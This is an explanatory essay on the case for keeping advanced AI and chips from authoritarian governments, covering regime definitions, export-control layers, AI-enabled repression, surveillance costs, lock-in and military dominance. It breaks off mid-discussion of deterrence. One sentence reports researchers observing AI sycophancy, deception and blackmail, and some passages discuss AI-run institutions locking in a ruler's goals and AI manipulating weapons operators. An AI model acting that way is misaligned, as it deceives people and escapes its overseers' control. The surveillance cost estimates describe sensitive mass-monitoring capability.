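# Why AI-governance advocates argue for keeping advanced AI from authoritarian governments

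## The argument and the terms it uses

AI governance is the work of deciding what rules states and companies should set for building and using artificial intelligence. Many people in the field argue that the most capable AI systems, and the chips that run them, should not reach authoritarian governments. They fear that AI would let such a government repress its own people easily and permanently, and give it power over other states. The argument already shapes policy. The last three US administrations have restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, and in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add tougher limits to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

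The case has four parts, and a person can hold some of them without the others:

- The repression claim: AI can greatly strengthen a government's hold over its own people.
- The dominance claim: a state that leads in AI could gain power over other states.
- The safer-holder claim: the same systems are less dangerous in the hands of democratic governments.
- The denial claim: other countries can keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments, and can do so at an acceptable cost.

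Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, defends all four. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders and that people will go only so far, whereas AI would have no such limits. If one country's military alone controlled AI of this kind, it is hard to see, he writes, how other countries could defend themselves. On why some governments would be safer holders, Anthropic says on its policy page that governments which answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US foreign-policy think tank, adds that authoritarian regimes are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so an AI race that they led would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. As for denial, Amodei calls chips and chipmaking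 tools the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, but he doesn't expect blocking them to gain more than a few years, since China will in time build its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on US-Chinese competition, estimates that democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

If nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker armed with advanced AI, a possibility that Amodei discusses and doubts, the dominance claim is much weaker. The repression claim still stands, because evenly matched powers could each repress their own populations. Someone who believes in both dangers but expects Chinese firms to make whatever chips they cannot buy has no reason to support the policy.

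The safer-holder claim matters less to the danger of repression than to that of dominance. A Chinese dissident is better off if the police lack a tool, however the US government uses its own copy. But slowing one state in the race for dominance leaves another ahead, so the policy makes sense only if the state ahead is the less dangerous of the two.

### Advanced AI and authoritarian government

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors, including systems that could do most expert intellectual work. Much of the argument depends on the successors. Amodei uses "powerful AI" for systems that would outdo a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, he thought such systems could be one or two years away,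 or considerably further.

Most of what researchers know about AI and repression concerns narrow tools, such as the face-recognition cameras and number-plate readers that police forces use now. Applying those findings to advanced AI requires a further inference.

An authoritarian government is one that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections and that courts, press and opposition do not effectively limit. It is hard to decide which countries meet this definition. Researchers often use the Regimes of the World classification, which sorts countries into four types using data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of countries of each type at the end of 2025.

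| Type | What sets it apart | Countries | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 2.3 billion (28%) | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness to make them meaningful | 57 | 3.8 billion (46%) | India, Russia, Singapore |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 1.6 billion (19%) | Brazil, United Kingdom, United States |
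| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and protected civil liberties | 31 | 0.6 billion (7%) | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74% of humanity living in the autocracies. These counts are less certain than they look. As Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains, V-Dem asks an average of five experts per topic in each country, and a statistical model combines their answers into scores with a margin of uncertainty. To count as a democracy, a country needs multiparty elections that the experts consider free and fair, and a score above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy. Zambia scored 0.49 from 1994 to 2004 and counted as an autocracy. Its score then rose just above 0.5 and it counted as a democracy, though its institutions had barely changed.

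V-Dem places borderline countries in a grey zone. Thirteen of the democracies could be autocracies and eight of the autocracies could be democracies, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. Other scholars draw the line elsewhere. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who devised the classification, found that it disagreed with existing datasets in 7 to 12% of cases, counting each country in each year as one case, and that it more often classed regimes with manipulated elections as autocracies.

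Political scientists can tolerate these errors, but in a rule that names countries they determine who may buy. A ban on exports to every autocracy in V-Dem's table would cut off India and Singapore. It would also cut off Indonesia and Mexico, which are in the grey zone on the autocratic side, but not Malaysia, which is in the grey zone on the democratic side. Ukraine would be cut off too, because V-Dem lists it as an electoral autocracy, although Amodei names it among the democracies that most need AI for their defence. A ban on exports to closed autocracies alone would still allow sales to Russia. Countries also move between types faster than anyone replaces a large data centre. In 2025, Bangladesh became a closed autocracy and the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy.

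Advocates mostly avoid the difficulty by naming China. Anthropic says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) because no other regime is as able to use the best AI to entrench authoritarian rule. That reason depends on capability as much as regime type, and it leaves open what to do about the other 91 autocracies.

### The layers of access

An access restriction is any rule or company policy that keeps chips, computing power, models or AI services from a given country, firm or person. Its effect depends on which of these resources it restricts.

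Chipmaking tools are the most fundamental input, because a government whose firms have the machines and the skill to run them can produce its own chips and use them without anyone's permission. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Anthropic argues that without these machines, Chinese firms will remain unable to make enough good chips to challenge the US lead, especially if governments also close the gaps in the rules on older deep-ultraviolet machines and their servicing.

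A government that buys finished chips can train and run models on its own soil for any purpose, and the seller has little say in how the chips are used after delivery. Governments usually restrict these sales through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before a listed good or technology may go to certain countries or users. Because chips can be smuggled past these controls, some legislators want every exported chip to carry a tag that shows where it ends up.

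Remote access means renting chips in another country's data centre without owning or importing them. While the contract lasts, a customer can do nearly everything with rented compute (processing power for AI) that an owner could, including training a model from scratch. But the operator can end the arrangement, and so can the government of the country where the chips are. Laws written for goods don't work well for remote access, because nothing crosses a border when a firm in Beijing rents a machine in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department has begun to require licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China, as Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

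Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Restricting access to weights means guarding them against theft and not publishing them. This is no longer possible for open-weight models, whose developers have already released the weights to everyone.

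AI services give the user the least control. The customer sends requests and gets answers, while the company keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can close the account. A government could still use these services for a lot of useful work, such as programming or sorting documents, for as long as the company let it.

Companies can act at this layer without waiting for a law. In September 2025 Anthropic barred firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's stated reason, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is that the law in such places can compel a firm to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in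 China.

The layers overlap. A firm that cannot buy chips may rent them. A firm with access to a service can use it for distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Open weights are free to download, but running them for a whole security apparatus takes many chips. Advocates emphasize compute largely because nearly every other route to advanced AI still requires it.

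### Who makes the argument

The advocates have overlapping goals but different reasons for them. Among companies, Anthropic has argued the case most forcefully, and it has a commercial stake because Chinese laboratories compete with it. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite interest. According to Eastland, it led the lobbying that removed an earlier export measure from the defence bill in 2025.

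Security think tanks reason about the balance of power. The Carnegie Endowment paper, for instance, focuses on how democracies can stay ahead by attracting and building more data centres. This strategy is compatible with denying chips to rivals but does not depend on it.

Researchers on long-term risk care most about how long a bad outcome would last. Their central fear is lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime's rule, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They may worry more about a small chance of permanent tyranny than a large chance of a bad decade. Many of them worry about any small group that might use AI to seize power, whether in a democracy or elsewhere, so they are less comfortable supporting a policy of arming one side.

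Legislators talk mainly about national security, and they name China. The current bills have sponsors from both US parties (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three, summed up two of them as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China". A legislator can support those two because of the dominance claim alone, without having a view about Chinese citizens' freedom.

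Many human-rights groups prefer rules that restrict uses of AI to rules that restrict countries. Such a law might forbid the mass tracking of demonstrators by any police force. Some academic work supports this approach. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) distinguish authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices and trace six AI systems from conception to use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ significantly between kinds of regime. The features were police access to pooled administrative records, gaps in regulation, and human overseers who did not do their part, and they appeared in varying combinations.

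Six cases, chosen partly because public documents existed, cannot show how common abuse is under either kind of government, and the comparison deliberately leaves out differences of scale. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat a country's regime type as a sufficient test. The practical problem with rules on how AI is used is enforcement. A company that provides an AI service can see some of what its customers do and cut them off, but a chip exporter cannot inspect a police data centre in Xinjiang.

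Amodei does not rank the actors he fears by regime type either. He considers who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression, and lists four groups in order of severity. The CCP comes first, because China combines AI capability second only to that of the United States with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies competitive in AI come second. He wants them armed against autocracies, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its forces on its own people. Third are non-democratic countries with large data centres, which could seize the machines and run advanced AI on them, though they could not push the technology forward. AI companies come last, and he admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to include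 them. They have the expertise and the users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei considers democracies a greater danger than countries with weak legal protections that host very large data centres. He would still supply democracies with advanced AI, within limits, because he sees no other way to counter the CCP. He advises caution about the data centres but does not call for a ban, since they might also help democracies compete with China.

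## The claim that AI would let rulers repress without human cooperation

A dictator depends on soldiers and police to use force, informers and censors to find opponents, officials to run the state, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for it all. Soldiers can refuse to fire, informers can keep quiet, officials can lose files and workers can strike. Rulers pay or frighten most people into cooperating most of the time, but they can't be sure of it. Amodei and others argue that AI could end this dependence by taking over these people's work, one function after another.

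Refusal to take part in repression mattered twice at the end of the Cold War. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, although the government had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen to stop them. Some of the militiamen did not turn up. Local party officials asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and pulled the forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners who had detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Alpha's officers refused, some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

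If these governments had owned machines that could clear a square on command, the reluctance of militiamen and commandos would not have mattered. The outcome might still have been the same, because the leaders wavered too. Party officials called off the Leipzig operation, and Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in East Germany in their barracks. The economist Bryan Caplan (2010) attributes the whole Soviet collapse to leaders who were too half-hearted to kill on the scale needed to stay in power. If he is right, obedient machines would have made little difference without leaders willing to use them.

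Refusal can also fail to prevent repression. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead the 38th Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. AI would therefore remove a real limit on repression, but rulers have often overcome that limit without AI.

A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. Suppose that clearing a city takes 8,000 police today and would take 200 drone operators in the future. The ruler could pick the 200 most loyal, pay them well and station them far from the crowd. But each operator, and each engineer who maintains the drones, would matter far more than any one police officer does now. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay on AI and political power, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine note that fewer people would have to go along with an order to an automated army, and that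 code rather than social norms would determine who may give one. They are unsure whether this would make coups easier or harder.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei lists four ways AI could strengthen an autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Some require much more progress in AI than others.

Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers and riot police. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all coordinated by a stronger one, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He acknowledges that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible. His version would need machines that can track individuals without an operator, plus factories, power and repairs for an enormous fleet. Until robots can do the building and maintenance too, the fleet will depend on many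 workers who could strike. A few thousand machines that would fire on a demonstration when the police refused would require much less, and might have been enough to suppress the 1989 protests in Leipzig.

China has already invested in police robots that could attack dissidents, according to *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the student journal *Georgetown Security Studies Review*. But governments may not be the only ones with such weapons. Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. He adds that people with much worse aims than resisting a dictator would also get them.

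Surveillance tools would replace informers, censors and the analysts who read their reports. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An authoritarian government doesn't need to break into networks it already controls, and today's language models can read and sort messages. But a model has to infer hidden opinions from traces in what people write, buy and do, and people who know they are being monitored will try to leave fewer traces.

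Propaganda is the most speculative of the four. Amodei suggests that an AI agent that got to know people over years could brainwash "many (most?)" of them into any ideology, so that they accepted repression that most populations would rebel against. Such an agent would replace the teachers, journalists and party workers who spread the official line, and if it worked well enough, the ruler would need much less force. His evidence is that some people today form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while using them. This shows that chatbots can strongly influence some users, but not that a government could instil a chosen belief in a whole population, many of whom would know who was running the chatbot.

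AI could also weaken opposition without changing anyone's mind, because people who spend dozens of hours a week with AI companions have less time to organise, as an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review points out. Organisation seems to matter. The article cites the political scientist Eva Bellin, who partly attributes the different results of the Arab Spring in Tunisia and Egypt to Tunisia's strong, independent trade union, which pressed the new government to become democratic. Egypt's rulers had repressed or co-opted such groups. Weakening opposition this way would not require a great advance in AI, but it would presumably weaken democratic societies too.

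AI that gives strategic advice would replace planners and generals. It might also help dictatorships handle information, which they have long done badly. Von Knebel thinks better use of information is arguably the advantage democracies are most likely to lose, because AI could let a central government process the amounts of data that Soviet planners couldn't. However, Soviet planners also had false data, because managers had reasons to misreport what they produced. A model given false reports will give bad advice unless it can check them against something else. Amodei imagines an adviser better than any human statesman, but it isn't clear how a ruler could tell whether an AI was that good.

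All four tools help the ruler only if the AI does what he wants. Amodei himself calls AI systems unpredictable and difficult to control, and lists sycophancy, deception and blackmail among the behaviours researchers have seen. A model that flatters the ruler is no more useful to him than a general who does the same. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but a government that holds the weights can retrain a model to comply.

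### What it would cost to read everything

Surveillance of text is close enough to existing technology that its cost can be estimated. Suppose a government wants to read everything a billion people write or say, and each produces 10,000 words a day, for a total of 10 trillion. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in an eight-hour shift, so the job would take about 83 million readers with no days off, or one for every 12 people under surveillance.

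In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 170,000 to 190,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. That was about one employee for every 180 people, or one employee or informer for every 60, so even the Stasi had to choose whom to watch.

Language models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so 10 trillion words are about 13 trillion tokens. In 2025, companies' list prices for text a model reads ranged from around $0.10 per million tokens for small models to $10 or more for some of the largest.

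| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.3 million | $0.5 billion | $0.50 |
| $1 | $13 million | $5 billion | $5 |
| $10 | $133 million | $49 billion | $49 |

Paying 83 million human readers $10,000 a year each would cost $830 billion a year. The government could also save money by having a $0.10 model read everything and pass 1% of it to a $10 model, which would bring the total to about $1 billion a year.

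These figures leave out several things:

- Much of the 10,000 words is speech, so the government would need microphones near everyone and would have to pay for transcription.
- Companies charge more for the text that a model writes than for what it reads, so detailed reports on each person would add to the bill.
- To notice that someone's views had changed over a month, a model would need either good summaries or the whole month's text. Rereading 30 days of text every day would multiply the cost by about 30.

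A security service would probably run an open-weight model on its own chips rather than send its citizens' messages to a foreign company. A model does roughly two calculations per token for each weight it uses. With 10 billion weights in use, processing 13 trillion tokens a day would take about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a 2022 design) at 40% of their peak speed. Large AI companies use many times that number. Restrictions that kept China from training the most advanced AI would therefore probably not stop it from monitoring messages this way, so they could protect Chinese dissidents mainly by preventing more demanding uses of AI.

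The comparison with the Stasi also slightly overstates what AI could do. Besides reporting what people said, informers befriended dissidents, drew out opinions that nobody had written down and set members of opposition groups against each other. People would also still have to act on what a model found. If it flagged one person in a thousand in a country of a billion people, police would have a million names to look into, an unknown share of them false alarms. Still, the government would no longer need to know in advance whom to watch, and it would learn much more reliably from people's messages than from informers. Refusing to inform on a neighbour would therefore protect him much less than before.

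### Rulers who no longer need workers

The economic version of the argument is about the rest of the population, beyond soldiers, police and informers. Drago and Laine argue that governments care for ordinary people because people produce wealth that the state can tax and can threaten its hold on power by voting or revolting. That gives governments a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, the state would get no return on educating them, and strikes would do it no harm.

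The model for this is the rentier state, which relies on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its citizens' work. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse and expect it to be stronger, since AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out and keeps improving. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if taxes on AI companies and their customers provided a share of government revenue like oil's in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

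Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by arguing that a credible threat of revolt pushes rulers to build a welfare state.

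So the economic argument depends on the argument about force. As long as people can revolt, a ruler whose wealth comes from AI has a reason to share it. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can always go back to repression, and that surveillance and drones would let him detect or defeat nearly any revolt. Norway avoided the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the intelligence curse too. If so, people who already live under authoritarian rule have the most to lose.

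Von Knebel draws a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. He argues that elites shared power largely because they needed mass armies and educated workers. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, when governments had to offer something to the people they were asking to fight. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with many gun owners are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger of revolt, as the unarmed Leipzig marchers showed.

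He concedes that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases. It's also possible that people won the vote because rulers needed soldiers but would keep it once that need disappeared. The United States, Britain and Germany all kept holding elections after they ended conscription, though they still needed workers.

The economic argument also requires very extensive automation. Iran was a rentier state in 1978, but a strike by oil workers helped bring down the Shah because his revenue depended on the people who ran the wells and refineries. A largely automated economy would have the same weakness as long as it needed some people whom the government couldn't quickly replace.

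Ownership is another difficulty for the comparison with oil. Oil lies under the ruler's own territory, but most authoritarian countries have no company that makes leading AI models. If their citizens lost their jobs to American or Chinese AI, much of the profit would go abroad, and their governments would lose tax revenue without gaining an income like that from oil. The comparison fits China, which has such companies, much better than it fits the others.

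### Whether such a regime could last

Whether lock-in is a realistic fear depends on how long a dictatorship could last. Caplan considered this for totalitarian regimes, the most extreme kind, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. He argues that totalitarianism is probably not a global catastrophic risk if something inherent in it made these regimes brief, but that later rulers could learn to avoid such endings if they were due to luck.

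Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. When he quoted that estimate on Econlib (2008), he added that if the chapter made readers afraid for their own future, they were taking him too seriously. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower, and a later version gives a figure below 1%, from what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The disagreement is partly about definitions. 80,000 Hours takes Caplan's 5% as the chance of *perpetual* totalitarianism and objects that most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual, but Caplan's estimate only required the regime to last a thousand years. None of these estimates is specifically about AI.

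Totalitarian states have usually fallen through war, resistance or a failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours. Others have ended when the ruling group split, as in Moscow in 1991. AI would affect these causes in different ways.

Surveillance and autonomous weapons would most directly obstruct revolt. Amodei stresses that the population would have no powerful AI of its own. New technology has helped rebels as well as rulers, and the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, gives the internet and encrypted messages as examples. Ord thinks the two effects might stay in balance, but he sees a credible chance of a shift towards control.

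Splits within the leadership are harder to prevent. A ruler could watch his ministers and generals as closely as he watches dissidents. 80,000 Hours thinks machine learning might also improve lie detection, which could help him employ only true believers. But someone has to run the AI systems, and whoever takes control of them takes control of the state. The dictatorship might survive the ruler's fall, because his successor would inherit a system of repression with few people in it who could refuse orders.

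Caplan considers succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. Its future leaders need to know about the freer countries it competes with, or it will fall dangerously behind, but that knowledge tends to demoralise them. One of the technologies that worried him was genetic testing, which he suggests a regime might use to defend itself, since political orientation is partly heritable. He quotes this passage of the chapter in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, on his blog Bet On It. AI could also ease the dilemma, because if AI systems did a country's research, its leaders could isolate their successors from foreign ideas with less harm to its technology.

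Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that AI able to do everything humans can do could preserve a detailed statement of someone's goals unchanged, by storing many copies and correcting errors. AI systems could then run institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years or longer, so a ruler who set this up would not need a human successor.

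Their claim is about what is technically feasible. It depends on engineers learning to make AI pursue the goals they give it, and on a ruler trusting the AI enough to hand over power. Holden Karnofsky had made lock-in part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he acknowledged that the idea had little support. He called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could link only to a set of informal notes by Riedel. The case for denying chips to authoritarian governments doesn't need lock-in on this scale, however, since it would be bad enough if AI helped a regime last 50 years longer.

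A regime that faced no danger at home could still lose a war, because the tools it uses to watch its own citizens would not protect it from a stronger foreign army. It would also need to keep up with its rivals in military uses of AI. Amodei's point that evenly matched powers could each repress their own people therefore holds only while they stay evenly matched. Caplan thinks that free countries also put pressure on totalitarian ones merely by existing, so he fears world government more than any other political development. He warns that countries might create one by uniting against other global dangers.

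## The claim that an authoritarian lead in AI would endanger other countries

The dominance claim is that a lead in AI would give an authoritarian ruler power over other countries as well as his own people. AI would speed up AI research, so a small lead would grow. The leading state would then use its better AI to design weapons, break into computers and plan strategy faster than others could respond.

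Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and full case that an authoritarian lead in AI would endanger other countries in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that spring. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts) alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in the rapid progress he predicted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. His argument depends on both, so this record gives it mixed support.

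### How a small lead could grow

Aschenbrenner starts with AI research because people do it entirely on computers. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay, he describes the job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. He thought AI could plausibly do this as well as the best humans by the end of 2027. A company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024.

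He estimated that better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient each year. He thought automated researchers could fit ten years of such gains into one, a 100,000-fold improvement that would lead to superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than any human.

He doesn't claim that a million times more research effort would make progress a million times faster, because experiments need chips and the automated researchers would have no more of them than the humans had. He also thinks the last tenth of a researcher's job could be hard to automate, which might delay everything by a couple of years. The best counterargument he has heard comes from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the top laboratories if more research effort matters so much. A likely answer is that academics lack compute, and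 automated researchers might be short of it too.

Faster progress makes a lead more valuable even if the lead doesn't get longer. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one a year behind the other. At the pace Aschenbrenner saw in 2024, the leader's algorithms would be about three times as efficient as the follower's. At ten times that pace, they would be 100,000 times as efficient, and a one-month lead would be worth as much as a ten-month lead had been before. But the follower would reach the same point a year later, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting power within that year.

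The follower could also catch up by copying. Aschenbrenner says the key algorithmic ideas could be conveyed in an hour's call, and that poor security at American laboratories made them easy to steal. China could even steal the weights of an automated researcher and use them to speed up its own AI research. If he is right, a lead lasts only as long as the leader can keep secrets or has far more chips. This is one reason advocates of restrictions care about both security and chips.

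Amodei makes the same argument with fewer numbers. In January 2026, he thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help, and he warned that whoever reached that stage first might be hard to catch. He therefore considers a delay of a few years very valuable. He expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, while China still can't produce enough advanced chips. He would refuse to sell China these chips even if powerful AI were much further off.

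### Whether the loop has begun

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk and spent 11 weeks studying confidential data at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, 2026). METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. But it said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

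These estimates are uncertain. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this feedback loop). Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about a company that gains if investors believe its progress is speeding up.

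Faster progress doesn't prove that AI self-improvement can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. That would require a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Better algorithms slow research by leaving fewer easy discoveries to make, but they also speed it up by producing more capable AI. They estimate that, to meet the condition, each one-point rise in a common index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

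In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a simple simulation. If AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth in the model would become infinite within six years. However, the simulation assumes complete automation of software research, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic had not reached it.

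AI is therefore probably speeding up AI research, at least at one company, but may not yet be able to sustain the acceleration. METR's study didn't compare Anthropic with Chinese laboratories, so it cannot show whether the American lead is growing. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A lead mainly in AI research would be much less useful to an army.

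### From better AI to military power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Aschenbrenner applies the same idea to war in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his essay. He compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the 20-to-30-year technological lead he thinks the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

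Technology was only part of the reason. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the losses were so uneven because the coalition's better weapons could exploit serious Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. The coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The coalition also already had its weapons and trained crews, whereas a country whose AI designed a better aircraft would still have to build it.

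Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve that problem. Until they do, existing industry matters a great deal, so a Chinese lead is more worrying than one held by a country with few factories. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

Winning battles is also different from controlling a country. The United States had an enormous technological advantage over the Taliban and still lost Afghanistan after 20 years. But if AI could replace the police, informers and soldiers an occupier depends on, as advocates suggest in the argument about repression, occupation would become much easier. An AI-equipped dictatorship might be able to hold territory that earlier conquerors had to give up.

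The closest precedent for a decisive lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union or to stop the Soviets from building their own bomb, and the monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. This may reflect the limits of the weapon more than American restraint, since the United States had only about 50 bombs at the time. The American case is also weak evidence of what Stalin would have done with a monopoly.

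### Deterrence, defences and the balance of power

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to doubt that AI could make conquest possible. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrents. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Amodei is less sure, but he also worries that AI could help find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons still worked, he argues, an attacker might bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible but considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence.

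An attacker would need to be very confident of success, though. One American ballistic-missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so a single submarine that the attacker missed could destroy many of its cities. A government couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to trust its AI's prediction that the plan would work. Disabling the warning satellites would not stop surviving submarines from retaliating. Amodei's point about calling a bluff seems stronger, because it doesn't require such a technical feat. Also, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and deterrence has never given much protection to countries with neither a bomb nor a reliable nuclear ally.

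A second doubt is that defences will improve too. Countries could use drones against drones, secure their computers and teach people to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that these defences would only work with AI about as powerful as the attacker's. This is too strong as a general rule, since defenders often have a much easier task. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, drove Russian warships out of the western Black Sea with missiles and sea drones. A defender with last year's AI might still manage if AI improves little in a year, so Amodei's reply depends on the argument that progress will accelerate rapidly.

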